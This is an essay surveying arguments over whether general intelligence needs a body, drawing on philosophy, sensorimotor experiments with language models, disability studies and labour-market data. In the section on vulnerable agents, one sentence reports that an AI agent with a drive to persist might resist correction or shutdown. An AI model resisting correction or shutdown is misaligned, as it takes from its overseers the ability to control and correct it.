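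Another argument comes from child development. In *Embodiment as a Necessary A Priori of General Intelligence*, Kremelberg (2019) reviewed findings from neuroscience, concluded that people need a body to develop advanced cognition, including language, and inferred that an AGI would need a physical body too. Tan and Jaiswal also defend the learning claim, as well as the evidence claim, in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*.

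The argument is weak where it moves from people to machines. *What General Intelligence Requires* treats human intelligence as a sample of one, and warns against confusing what any general intelligence needs with what this example happens to have. Every intelligent animal also has cells and needs food, but few people would put those in a definition of AGI. Children also can't replace experience with reading. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text behind a model such as GPT-3. A child may need to handle cups to learn about them because she has only a few years and can't draw on that much text. That would support the weak form of the learning claim for people, but leave it open for machines with more text.

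*NeuroAI and Beyond* defines an embodied system as one that is autonomous, senses and acts on its surroundings, and has an identity that persists through time. The system can be physical, biological or simulated. This makes the paper's hypothesis easier to satisfy than it sounds, because a system wouldn't need a robot body if it had spent long enough in a simulated one inside a good physics program.

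### Having something to lose

Another argument for bodies concerns motivation. A chatbot doesn't have to do anything to keep itself going, and perhaps for that reason nothing matters to it. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) proposes that having a vulnerable body could make things matter to an AI system.

They describe two conditions of physical life, using terms from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. "Being-in-the-world" means that an agent is part of its environment, so events can damage its sensors, its limbs or the process that chooses its actions. "Being-towards-death" means that an agent drifts towards states from which it can't recover, unless it works to avoid them. Most simulated agents don't face the second condition, because the program resets them after each failure.

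An agent under both conditions has to maintain itself, and a good way to do so is to keep its options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues measure this by "empowerment", which is how much an agent's actions influence the variety of future states. A dead agent has no empowerment, since every action leaves it in the same state. Keeping options open for a long time requires an accurate model of causes, which should carry over to new situations better than habits tied to one task. Other agents also affect which futures remain possible, so protecting them can be in the agent's own interest. The agent may come to treat a reliable partner almost as part of itself.

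The cited experiments are computer simulations and give only partial support. In one, an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a "pet" could move around more. Its objective didn't include helping, but its representation of its situation included the pet's states. In another, two agents each had to keep their internal condition in balance to survive. An agent that could only observe its partner's condition didn't help. It helped only when a designer made the partner's deviations from balance part of its own drive, so being vulnerable and seeing another's vulnerability were not enough to produce care.

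The argument doesn't require a physical body either. Christov-Moore and colleagues list ways to simulate vulnerability, such as adding noise to worn sensors, weakening motors with use and giving the agent an energy store that runs down. They also acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist people who tried to correct it or shut it down. Responding to earlier work by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, one of Christov-Moore's co-authors, Ma and Narayanan argue that survival is just a difficult, long-term goal. They expect that a hard enough goal in a complex enough digital environment would have the same effect, but they have no example of a system where it has.

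### Searle's robot and Wang's laptop

In 1980 John Searle imagined himself in a room with a set of rules, written in English, for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His answers satisfy the Chinese speakers outside, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Some of his critics replied that a computer would surely understand something if it were put inside a robot that had a television camera and could walk about and hammer nails.

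Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of the symbols he hands out drive the motors, though he doesn't know this. He still matches shapes according to rules and understands no more than he did in the room, so on this view a body only adds more symbols.

If Searle is right, a body is not sufficient for understanding, but it could still be necessary, so his argument doesn't refute the hypothesis in *NeuroAI and Beyond*. Harnad's scheme also offers a way to resist the argument, because an iconic representation is not a symbol, and a system that uses such representations is doing something other than matching symbols by rule. Searle could reply that a digital camera delivers numbers, which he could also process by rule. This dispute is about understanding, and both sides can agree that the robot hammers nails competently,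 so it has little bearing on definitions of AGI that judge performance alone. But anyone who says that the desk system has only "simulated" general intelligence has to explain why a robot running the same kind of program would have real general intelligence.

Wang argued that a laptop obviously has a body. Its keyboard and touchpad are sensors, its screen and speaker are actuators, and its network connection is both. Its users are as much a part of the real world as the floor under a robot. He did find one important difference between laptops and robots. People adapt to a program by learning to type only what it will accept and by waiting while it works, but physical surroundings such as a staircase don't adapt to a robot.

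Wang therefore proposed calling a system embodied if it adapts to its experience and works under realistic conditions, with uncertain knowledge and limited time and memory. His own system, NARS, ran on an ordinary computer and exchanged sentences in a formal language. The meaning of "Garfield" in NARS depended on the relations the system had encountered between that term and others, such as "cat", "lazy" and "comic strip", and could change as it learned more. Wang also used this to answer the Chinese dictionary argument, since a system in a conversation gets feedback on what it says, while a dictionary stays the same whatever its reader does.

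Wang's proposal resembles what Ziemke calls historical embodiment in *Are Robots Embodied?*, the result of a history of interaction with an environment. In this sense the learning claim is plausible, but it has little to do with robots. A language model whose parameters stay fixed after training would do poorly by Wang's standard even if it controlled robotic arms, while a purely digital system that kept learning from its users could do well.

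Ma and Narayanan agree that intelligence doesn't require a robot, but reject Wang's premise, because they don't count a computer as the body of the program it runs. Neither side treats a particular kind of hardware as essential. *Some Requirements for Human-like Robots* (2009) argues that although a robot must have a body, it doesn't follow that intelligence needs a particular type of body, or that all thinking is about sensing and moving.

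### Four properties without a body

Ma and Narayanan try to show directly that intelligence can do without a body. From five established definitions of intelligence they extract four properties, and they argue that any agent with all four is intelligent. They then ask what each property needs:

- **Motivation** needs a ranking of better and worse states. Symbols alone don't provide one, so it must come from outside, for instance from people who rate a system's answers.
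- **Prediction** doesn't even need grounding. Language models predict text well enough to pass a version of Turing's test by learning statistical patterns.
- **Understanding causes** needs interaction with an environment that follows consistent rules, so that the agent can find out which of its actions change what. The environment can be digital.
- **Learning from experience** needs a way to tell good states from bad ones and a way to reach the better ones. Programs have done this by trial and error in chess and Go.

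Since none of the four needs a body, they conclude that intelligence doesn't either. They illustrate this with a hypothetical language model that has tools and a file system and must earn a certain amount of money online. A cooperative person gets it past websites that block bots and transfers the money, but the model must come up with all the ideas.

This argument shows only that each of the four properties can exist without a body in some system, as when a Go program learns from experience or a language model predicts text. The learning claim is about general intelligence, so refuting it would require a single system with all four properties across a wide range of tasks. The money-maker would come close, but it is hypothetical. The example also relies on people who rate the answers and a helper who deals with the websites, all of whom have bodies. It therefore counts against the view that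 a system needs a body of its own, but does not show that intelligence could arise in a world without bodies.

The four properties do not include physical intuition, a working sense of how objects move, fall and break. Ma and Narayanan accept that embodiment may be necessary for it, but say that intelligence means mastery of one's own environment, and that an agent in a digital environment can manage without knowing how things fall. But one of their five source definitions, by Legg and Marcus Hutter, measures an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". If that range includes kitchens and building sites, an agent that knows only the internet lacks some of the ability this definition measures. Even *A Definition of AGI*, which leaves out motor skills, includes a test of physical intuition.

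If we add physical intuition as a fifth property, the short proof fails, because one of the properties may now need a body. But Ma and Narayanan also argue that a system with enough data and computation could in theory learn physical intuition by watching, since AI systems have learned some physical concepts, including gravity, from visual input alone. If watching is enough, their case against the strong form of the learning claim doesn't depend on leaving out physical intuition. However, they say that learning this way would be extremely inefficient and that a body "may be the only tractable way" to do it. They also expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because it is so hard to build a digital world as rich as the physical one. They therefore come close to conceding the weak form of the claim once physical intuition counts.

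### How much about bodies gets into language

Experiments can partly show how much a system can learn second-hand. Xu and colleagues compared language models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's ratings. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 raters and one with 3,500, and covered 18 dimensions. Seven weren't tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or how concrete a word's meaning is. Six measured how far people experience the thing through a given sense, and five how far they experience it through actions of a given body part. "Flower", for example, gets one rating for smell and another for actions with the torso. The models received the same instructions as the human raters.

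For each dimension, the researchers asked whether a model's ratings resembled an individual person's as closely as two people's ratings resembled each other. They tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned from text alone, and GPT-4 and Gemini, whose training included images. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no credible evidence that the model fell short.

| Type of dimension | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
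|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

GPT-4 was the only model to succeed on anything in the sensory and motor rows. For touch and for hand and arm actions, its ratings matched an individual person's more closely than another person's ratings did. Individual raters have quirks, so a model that gives something like a consensus answer will often agree with each of them more than they agree with one another. The closer match therefore does not mean that GPT-4's ratings reflect more knowledge of hands than people have.

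Training on images appears to have helped. The gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was larger on dimensions more closely related to vision in human ratings, and the strength of that relation explained about 70% of the variation in the gains, compared with 26% for PaLM and Gemini. Ratings of touch also improved, although neither newer model had a sense of touch. The comparison can't isolate the effect of images, because the companies disclosed little about training and the newer models may have differed in other ways.

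All four models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The pattern is more interesting, but Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for it. People may seldom describe their movements in writing, which would leave a model with little to learn from. Or concepts of movement may depend more than other concepts on having moved. Only the second supports the learning claim, since better text could fix the first problem.

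In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tried to close the gap without a body. They gave GPT-4o-mini further training on human ratings of words, then tested it on 1,572 English concepts. Their main measure compares how far apart words are in the model's sensory and motor ratings with how far apart they are in people's. A score of 1 means that the distances fall in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Training on English ratings raised the score from 0.19 to 0.72, and training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's score for motor features also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

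No robot took part in any of this, so a system can reproduce much of what people report about bodily experience without having any, though the ratings came from people with bodies. The improvement was also fragile. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on a question-and-answer version of the task and then asked it for ratings, it did no better than the original model on five of the 11 dimensions. The improvement therefore probably came partly from learning how to fill in a rating scale.

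Neither experiment measures intelligence. Someone born without a sense of smell might rate "rose" unusually low for smell, but that wouldn't mean she reasons poorly. A model with perfect ratings might still crush a rose when picking it up.

### People who lack a limb or a sense

Watching someone move activates the observer's motor system as well as the visual one. According to motor theories of action recognition, people understand a movement by unconsciously imitating it. If so, people who have never had hands should find hand movements harder to recognise. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested this in 2016 with people born without upper limbs, and concluded that they did not. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* sums up several such studies, which found that people who had never had hands understood hand actions as accurately and as fast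 as others, with the same biases and very similar brain networks. It also reports efficient recognition of facial expressions in people born with facial paralysis.

A follow-up, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, again found that people born without upper limbs recognised mimed hand actions as efficiently as anyone else. Unlike the earlier study, it concluded that simulating a movement with the relevant limb helps when recognition is difficult. Having hands would then help people recognise actions in difficult conditions, though ordinary recognition would not require them.

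Experience of having a hand matters more in a different test, in which participants see a picture of a hand at some angle and decide whether it is a left or a right one. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that people respond more slowly when it would be awkward to put their own hand in the pictured position, which suggests that they imagine doing so. In *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) found that people born with one hand made more errors on this test than either amputees who had lost a hand or people with two hands. The amputees' earlier experience of seeing and moving the missing hand may have been enough to prevent the extra errors.

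Blind people's knowledge of colour is a closer parallel to a language model's position. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight represented colour concepts, and responded to them, much as sighted people do. People can learn about shape by touch instead of sight, but they can't learn by touch that a banana is yellow. Much of this knowledge must come from what other people say, and from reasoning about it. Language can therefore teach one person at least some kinds of knowledge that others learned through a sense.

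These cases are evidence against the idea that each concept requires experience with the matching body part, but they don't show that a mind could do without a body altogether. The study of facial expressions calls its result an existence proof, and acknowledges that its participants may have developed unusually efficient vision to compensate for their paralysis. People born without hands may use their feet, and can learn to control new limbs. Blind children explore by touch and sound. Researchers can study people who lack a hand, a mobile face or sight, but nobody has grown up without a body. Language models have no body, but they learned from text written by people who do.

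## Do physical tasks count towards generality?

A system that became intelligent without a body could still fall short of AGI if physical tasks count towards generality. Most of the arguments on this question support a narrower conclusion than they first seem to.

### The case for counting physical work

In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, asked Karpathy how to measure progress towards AGI. Karpathy said he still defines AGI as it was defined when OpenAI started, as a system that could do any economically valuable task at human performance or better. He said people start by excluding all physical work, and he called this "a pretty major concession".

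The definition he remembers is stricter than the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which covers only *most* such work. Under his version, the desk system doesn't qualify because it can't mend a roof.

The definition that included physical work isn't necessarily better because it came earlier, and Turing had separated physical from intellectual capacities decades before it. Karpathy's complaint is stronger as a point about honesty, because people who drop the tasks that are hardest for machines but keep the name have made the goal easier to reach. In the same interview, he contrasted motor tasks with "intelligence tasks" such as problem-solving, so he seems to count lifting because people pay for it, not because he thinks it takes much intelligence.

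In the blog post *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline* (2025), Daniel Miessler accepts Karpathy's definition as "pure" but prefers to define AGI by whether companies replace knowledge workers with it, because that is what matters most to people. This is a good reason to watch for that event but a weak one for calling the system general, because a roofer has just as much reason to care whether a machine can do her job.

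In July 2026 Yann LeCun, replying to the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, pointed to two things that were still missing: household robots, and self-driving cars that learn to drive as teenagers do. The first is a missing ability, so it bears directly on whether physical tasks count towards generality. The second is about how machines learn, since driverless taxis already carry passengers but a teenager can learn to drive with only some tens of hours of practice. The same criticism would apply to a system that learned tax law far more slowly than a student, even though tax law involves no physical tasks.

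Tan and Jaiswal, who work at a research agency in Singapore, consider the objection that AGI is about high-level learning, planning and reasoning, while navigation and motor control are just robotics. They answer that the same argument could exclude vision and language, which nearly everyone counts as parts of AI, and leave only abstract learning, planning and reasoning. AI researchers spent decades on such abstractions in hand-written programs, and Tan and Jaiswal think those programs left out much of what makes the problem hard.

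This is a serious challenge to any definition that keeps some senses and drops others, as *A Definition of AGI* does when it gives points for vision and none for touch. But it doesn't prove that motor control belongs on the list. Someone could respond by removing vision too, or could keep language because people use it in almost every other kind of cognitive work, whereas tasks like drafting a contract or proving a theorem rarely depend on motor skill.

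Tan and Jaiswal also argue that even abstract planning has to take bodies into account. A route is no use if the doorway is too low or the floor can't bear the load, and a child-sized robot would have to reach the same goal differently from one the size of a truck. That is a reason to require knowledge of bodies and buildings, but not physical ability, since an architect who uses a wheelchair can design a staircase that she will never climb.

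### The argument from paralysis

A person who loses the ability to move does not lose general intelligence. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes a 2026 version of this argument by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They argue that motor abilities should not be a prerequisite for intelligence, because the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and his physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. They also argue that general intelligence does not require every ability, since humans have it but cannot control eight arms independently as an octopus can.

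In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, Will Conner objected that Hawking was an embodied human being who acted on his own goals with technical help, so he was not much like a machine without a body. This matters most for the learning claim, because Hawking grew up with a working body and became ill as a student. His case therefore can't show that someone could develop general intelligence without one.

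Daniel Story objects to defining AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do. He counts motor control among people's core cognitive abilities, so a disembodied alien might be intelligent without meeting the definition. Whether he is right depends on what "cognitive" covers and also on the word "almost", since a system could perhaps lack motor control and still do almost all the other tasks.

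The best reply to the argument from paralysis is that having a working body is different from being able to learn to control one. Hawking's illness destroyed the nerve cells that carry commands from the brain to the muscles, but not necessarily his ability to learn. If engineers had connected a robot arm to the parts of his brain that plan movement, he might have learned to use it. The desk system would be like him only if it could also learn to use a robot arm.

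This reply preserves part of the task claim, but only by counting what a system could learn as well as what it can already do. It therefore needs a limit on training, because even a small neural network can learn to move an arm along a useful path if it gets enough demonstrations. Without a limit, the requirement would exclude almost nothing. LeCun's example of the teenager suggests that a reasonable limit is about as much practice as a person would need.

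The reply does not cover every motor disability, however. The cerebellum coordinates movement and helps people learn new movements, and someone with severe damage to it may be bad at learning to control any body, including a robotic one. If she can still reason, plan, hold a conversation and learn history, few people would say she has lost her general intelligence. So even the capacity to learn motor control does not seem necessary for general intelligence, at least in a person who has most other abilities.

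The argument from paralysis, however, shows only that people can lack an ability and still be generally intelligent, which doesn't mean the ability adds nothing to generality. Blind people have general intelligence, and so do people who never learned to read or do algebra, but we still count vision, reading and algebra when we measure how broad a system's abilities are. The argument therefore supports the position of Morris and colleagues, who treat physical ability as something that increases generality but isn't a prerequisite for AGI. It doesn't support a scoring system that ignores physical ability and rewards vision.

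### Skill and intelligence

Another way to exclude physical tasks is to call them skills. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Emmanuel Pothos and Dominic Widdows draw on François Chollet's distinction between skill, which is how well someone does a particular thing, and intelligence, which involves some generality, adaptability and the ability to transfer what one has learned. A machine that folds one kind of shirt perfectly could therefore be exceptionally skilled without being intelligent.

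But the distinction applies to mental work as well as physical work. Drafting a standard lease is also a skill, and a program that could draft only leases would be as narrow as the shirt-folding machine. A carpenter who works out how to fit a door in a crooked old house, with a tool she has never used before, is adapting what she knows to a new problem. If intelligence is what lets people acquire and adapt skills, then a test of intelligence can include physical tasks.

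Pothos and Widdows suggest that people treat physical and intellectual tasks differently out of cultural habit. They write that for centuries people have taken penmanship as a sign of intelligence, but manual dexterity as "mere" skill. By the 1600s, teachers presented Robert Hooke's mechanics and Gottfried Leibniz's calculus as science, but not Hooke's gear-cutting machines or Leibniz's mine pumps. Pothos and Widdows think a task's complexity should decide whether it shows intelligence, regardless of whether it involves language, mathematics or manual labour.

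Complexity is hard to measure fairly, though. Clearing a dinner table feels simple to us, but a machine has to recognise hundreds of shapes, predict what will slip and adjust its grip. Tan and Jaiswal repeat an old saying in AI that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa. The bar exam looks more complex than housework if we go by how hard people find each task, but the order may be reversed if we go by how much a system must work out to do it.

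Pothos and Widdows also say that we don't call someone intelligent for learning to walk or ride a bicycle, since most people can do so. By that standard, understanding one's first language would not show intelligence either. The standard is sensible for comparing people, since an ability everybody has can't be used to distinguish them, but it is a poor one for judging a machine, which may lack that ability.

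### Strength, dexterity, control and understanding

"Physical tasks" covers at least four different things. *Strength* is the force a body can exert. *Dexterity* is precise handling, such as threading a needle, and it depends on both the hand and whatever controls it. *Real-time control* means choosing each movement fast enough while the situation changes, as a cyclist does in traffic. *Physical understanding* is another name for physical intuition.

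IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* draws part of this distinction by describing two types of physical intelligence: understanding the causal relations between objects and forces, and being able to coordinate a body in an environment. Hawking kept the first after he had lost most of the second, so he knew what would happen if someone dropped a cup even though he couldn't pick one up.

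The table shows whether each argument gives a reason for counting these four abilities towards general intelligence, a reason against, or neither.

| Argument | Strength | Dexterity | Real-time control | Physical understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI should do any valuable work (Karpathy) | For | For | For | For |
| Household robots are missing (LeCun) | Neither | For | For | For |
| Vision and language could go too (Tan and Jaiswal) | Neither | For | For | Neither |
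| Plans must fit the physical world (Tan and Jaiswal) | Neither | Neither | Neither | For |
| A paralysed person is still intelligent | Against requiring it | Against requiring it | Against requiring it | Neither |
| Skill is not intelligence | Against | Against, unless the movement is new | Against, unless the situation is new | For, if it carries over to new cases |

Strength has the weakest claim to count towards generality. Only the economic argument supports including it, and employers have long bought strength separately from intelligence, as with oxen. The case for physical understanding is the strongest, because none of the arguments here count against it and much desk work requires it. A structural engineer has to know how much load a beam can bear, so a desk system that matched structural engineers would already have a good deal of physical understanding.

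People disagree mainly about dexterity and real-time control. Real-time control is not always physical, since a fast video game or a live auction also demands quick responses to a changing situation. A definition could therefore require it without requiring a robot. Dexterity is harder to assess, because a clumsy performance may be caused by a poor gripper, a bad controller or both. A fair test would compare the system with a person operating the same gripper by remote control. If the person can thread a needle with it and the system can't, the gripper didn't cause the failure.

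### Would only a robot be convincing?

Researchers have no agreed test for AGI, so Tan and Jaiswal expect its recognition to depend on a subjective consensus among leading figures in the field. In their view, brilliant results on intellectual tasks and broad formal knowledge are not enough. They predict that good answers to written questions about common sense would convince some people, but that most "discerning" AI researchers will not be fully convinced until a system controlling a robot has succeeded in live, uncontrolled situations for an extended period. Their definition of embodiment includes virtual bodies, but this demonstration requires a physical one.

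As a prediction about researchers, this version of the evidence claim is about what would persuade them. A system could be generally intelligent for years before the experts agreed, or they could agree too soon. The prediction is also hard to test. Daily Nous reports that Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks already argue that current systems have general intelligence, without waiting for a robot. Four academics are not a majority, but even if a larger group agreed with them, a defender of the prediction could say that its members weren't discerning.

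Tan and Jaiswal also give reasons that concern evidence, not just opinion. The real world is unpredictable, changes while an agent is deciding, and never presents the same situation twice. A question about whether you can eat a banana leaves out most of what matters, such as whose banana it is, whether it is made of wax and whether the meal has started. Children cope with such things without needing a restart or retraining. If a machine did so for months, it would be hard to attribute its success to memorised answers.

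These are good reasons to distrust exams, but most of them can be addressed without a robot. Suppose the desk system ran a small insurance office for a year. Customers would lie, change their minds and ring up about situations that no test designer had imagined. The work would be live, uncontrolled and impossible to repeat exactly. We would learn little about the system's physical competence, because it wouldn't handle any objects, but the year might be about as good evidence of general reasoning as a year of housework.

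If a robot succeeded at many household tasks over a long period, that would be strong evidence of general intelligence, because the tasks need perception, planning and control to work together. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a system might know exactly how to carry a tray of glasses but drop it when a motor overheats. People who accept the evidence claim should therefore treat success in a robot trial as one good way to confirm general intelligence, but be slower to treat failure as proof of its absence.

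### How much work is physical?

Karpathy guessed that only 10 to 20 per cent of the economy is pure knowledge work, meaning work that someone could do from home, though he said he didn't know the numbers. Even that share would be worth a few trillion dollars in the United States alone. If he is right, a definition that covers only such work leaves out at least 80 per cent of paid work. Most measured estimates of the share of knowledge work are higher than his, but they measure different things.

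*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) used a US government database of worker surveys covering nearly 1,000 occupations. The paper classed an occupation as impossible to do at home if it met any of 15 conditions, for instance if most workers in it were outdoors every day, or if handling and moving objects was very important. Epoch AI, a research organisation, later used the same database but had the language model GPT-4o judge the individual tasks in each occupation. The consultancy McKinsey estimated the share of working hours that people spend on non-physical work (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

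Two further sources measure how many people actually work remotely. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people who worked from home for some or all of their hours in 2025. FRED's *All Full-Time Wage and Salary Workers* (2026), a data series based on a university-led survey, gives the percentage of full-time employees who spent no day of the previous week at a workplace.

| Source | What it measures in the US | Share |
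|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's guess | The economy that is only knowledge work | 10–20% |
| Dingel and Neiman | Jobs that people could do entirely at home | 37% |
| Dingel and Neiman | Wages paid for those jobs | 46% |
| Epoch AI | Job tasks that people could do remotely | 34% |
| Epoch AI | Occupations whose five most important tasks are all remote | 13% |
| McKinsey | Working hours spent on non-physical work | About 67% |
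| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Workers who worked from home for all their hours, 2025 | 10.5% |
| FRED | Full-time employees who were fully remote, May 2026 | 11.1% |

Part of the gap exists because some people who could work from home don't. Dingel and Neiman call their 37 per cent an upper bound, because they excluded only jobs with features that clearly rule out home working. They classed 98 per cent of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, at a time when schools were teaching remotely because of the pandemic. Classing teachers as unable to work from home would lower the figure by about six percentage points. Karpathy's guess is closest to the share of people who actually work entirely from home, although he was describing work that people could do there.

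The share of work that counts as remote also depends on whether one counts tasks, occupations or wages. A nurse writes notes and reads test results, so some of her tasks are remote although her job is not. This is how Epoch AI can class a third of tasks as remote but find that all five of the most important tasks are remote in only 13 per cent of occupations. The second figure falls within Karpathy's range, but it counts each occupation once, regardless of how many people work in it or what they earn. Weighting occupations by wages raises the share, because jobs that people can do at home tend to pay more.

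The biggest difference between the two measures is how they treat work that is done in person but isn't physical. Dingel and Neiman excluded occupations in which dealing directly with the public is very important, and this was the most common reason when a single condition was enough to exclude an occupation. But a hotel receptionist spends much of the day talking and typing, and a screen in the lobby could do some of that. Work of this kind probably explains much of the gap between 37 per cent of jobs and two-thirds of hours. McKinsey's two-thirds is separate from the 57 per cent of US work hours that the McKinsey Global Institute thinks current technology could in theory automate.

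How OpenAI's charter applies to the desk system depends on which figure we use. Non-physical work is most of the work if measured by McKinsey's hours, slightly less than half by Dingel and Neiman's wages, and little more than a third by their jobs. Dingel and Neiman also estimated that people could do more than 40 per cent of jobs at home in Sweden and the United Kingdom, but fewer than 25 per cent in Mexico and Turkey. A definition based on the economy could therefore make the same system an AGI in Sweden but not in Mexico, which is strange for a claim about intelligence.

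Karpathy returned to the subject in March 2026 with a weekend project, *US Job Market Visualizer*, in which he had a language model rate how much AI would reshape 342 occupations, on a scale from 0 to 10. Jason Ma (2026), in *An OpenAI cofounder ‘vibe coded’ an analysis of the U.S. labor market*, reported an average of 4.9, weighted by employment, with 6.7 for jobs paying over $100,000 and 3.4 for those paying under $35,000. Karpathy took the data down after a day, complaining that people had "wildly misinterpreted" it. The 4.9 is a rating of how much AI would reshape jobs, so it doesn't mean that 49 per cent of work is digital. The scores also can't show that physical jobs are safe from AI, because Karpathy told the model to treat physical presence as a natural barrier.

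A system without a body could still change the economy enormously. Epoch AI modelled this with a standard formula for total output:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of in-person work, α is the weight of remote work and A is the level of technology. ρ determines how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is low, in-person work becomes a bottleneck. Suppose R and N both start at 1, α is 0.34 and σ is 0.5. If nobody changed jobs, even unlimited remote work would raise output to only 1/0.66, or about 1.5, times its starting level.

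Epoch AI assumed that half of the displaced remote workers would move to in-person jobs, and that AI would multiply the remote workforce by 100 to 1,000. Under these assumptions, the US economy roughly doubled with σ at 0.5 and grew more than tenfold with σ at 10. Epoch AI considers the larger increase more likely. Its evidence for a high σ includes the pandemic, when roughly a third of US workers moved to remote work and output fell by only 9.2 per cent at the worst point. But Epoch AI acknowledges that many of those people may have had jobs they could always have done from home. If so, the pandemic is weak evidence that additional remote work can replace in-person work, for example that more accountants could make up for a shortage of roofers.

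## What does it mean to operate any body a human can?

The hardware claim makes people the standard, so anyone testing a system against it has to decide which people to compare it with, how much practice to allow and what counts as a different body. Testers need to define a different body first, because they have to describe a drone and an excavator in the same way before they can compare how fast a person and an AI system learn to use them.

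### Describing a platform

Four things describe a platform from the operator's side: what it senses, what commands it accepts, how it responds to them, and how fast the operator must control it.

| Platform | What the operator senses | Commands | Response | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | The road, the speed, forces on the body | Steering wheel and pedals | Turns quickly, but takes longer to stop at higher speeds | Corrections within about a second in traffic |
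| Excavator | The bucket, the engine's sound, the tilt of the cab | Two joysticks, plus pedals or levers for the tracks | A heavy arm swings and the soil resists unevenly | Slow, with time to stop and think |
| Camera drone | A video image, the battery level | Two small sticks | Drifts with the wind and its own momentum | Fast near obstacles, but many models hover if the pilot lets go |

Designer Dani Clode's Third Thumb, a robotic thumb that straps onto the little-finger side of the hand, is simple enough to describe almost completely. The version in *Intrinsic somatosensory feedback supports motor control* has two inputs, the pressure under each big toe. Pressing with one toe turns a motor between 10 and 175 degrees to bend the thumb, and pressing with the other turns a second motor between 10 and 80 degrees to move it sideways. Each motor's position is proportional to the pressure, and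 the rule is the same for every wearer.

Changing the controls can make the same body harder to operate. In *Evaluating Control Schemes for the Third Arm of an Avatar*, Laha, Bailenson and colleagues gave people a virtual third arm and three ways to move it. The arm extended from the chest, according to Road to VR's *Stanford Studies Control Schemes for Three-armed Avatars in VR*. People moved it by turning and tilting their heads, by rotating one hand controller in two directions, or by rotating one controller horizontally and another vertically. Using two controllers was significantly slower than either alternative, and participants found it harder than using one. A claim that someone can operate a third arm is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the controls.

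Whether a person can operate a platform also depends on which parts count as the platform. A typical camera drone has a small computer that adjusts its four motors hundreds of times a second to follow the pilot's stick commands. People can fly that drone, but they couldn't keep it level by setting each motor's speed by hand. The hardware claim therefore covers the drone with its computer but not the bare motors. Engineers who build a harness for an AI system also have to choose whether to connect the system to the sticks, to the motors, or to a humanoid robot that holds the sticks.

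### A new body as a new environment

One mathematical definition of intelligence already covers new bodies, at least in principle. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) draws on psychologists' definitions to describe intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then formalizes that idea.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns sending each other symbols. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, determines how likely each observation and reward is, given the same history. It therefore also sets the goal, since it determines what earns a reward. The universal intelligence of a policy is

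Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

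The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter give the example of an intelligence test that asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. A complicated polynomial fits these numbers and gives 58 next, but the test rewards the simpler answer, 10. Giving simple environments more weight likewise rewards an agent, on average, for preferring simpler explanations.

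A new body joined to the same world is another environment. Suppose an agent earns its reward by digging a trench with an excavator. The joysticks translate its actions into movements of the arm, and a camera translates the scene into observations. The agent exchanges symbols only with the combination of controls, machine and ground, so changing any of them changes its environment. For instance, two common joystick layouts swap the controls for the two main sections of the arm, so the same hand movement has a different effect in each, even with the same machine in the same trench. Legg and Hutter's sum includes both layouts, as long as a computer could simulate them. They point out that their definition leaves open which sensors and actuators an agent has, and that renaming the parts turns their set-up into the one control engineers use for a controller and a machine.

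But because of the weights, the machines people use barely affect the score. If describing the swapped joysticks takes ten extra bits, that excavator counts for 1/1,024 as much as the original. Suppose, with invented figures, that people use a million combinations of machine, surroundings and task, and that each takes at least 1,000 bits to describe. Together they contribute less than 10^(−295) to a score that can't exceed 1, so an agent could fail at all of them and still score almost the same. Legg and Hutter use the same arithmetic to explain why Deep Blue, which played only chess, scores very low.

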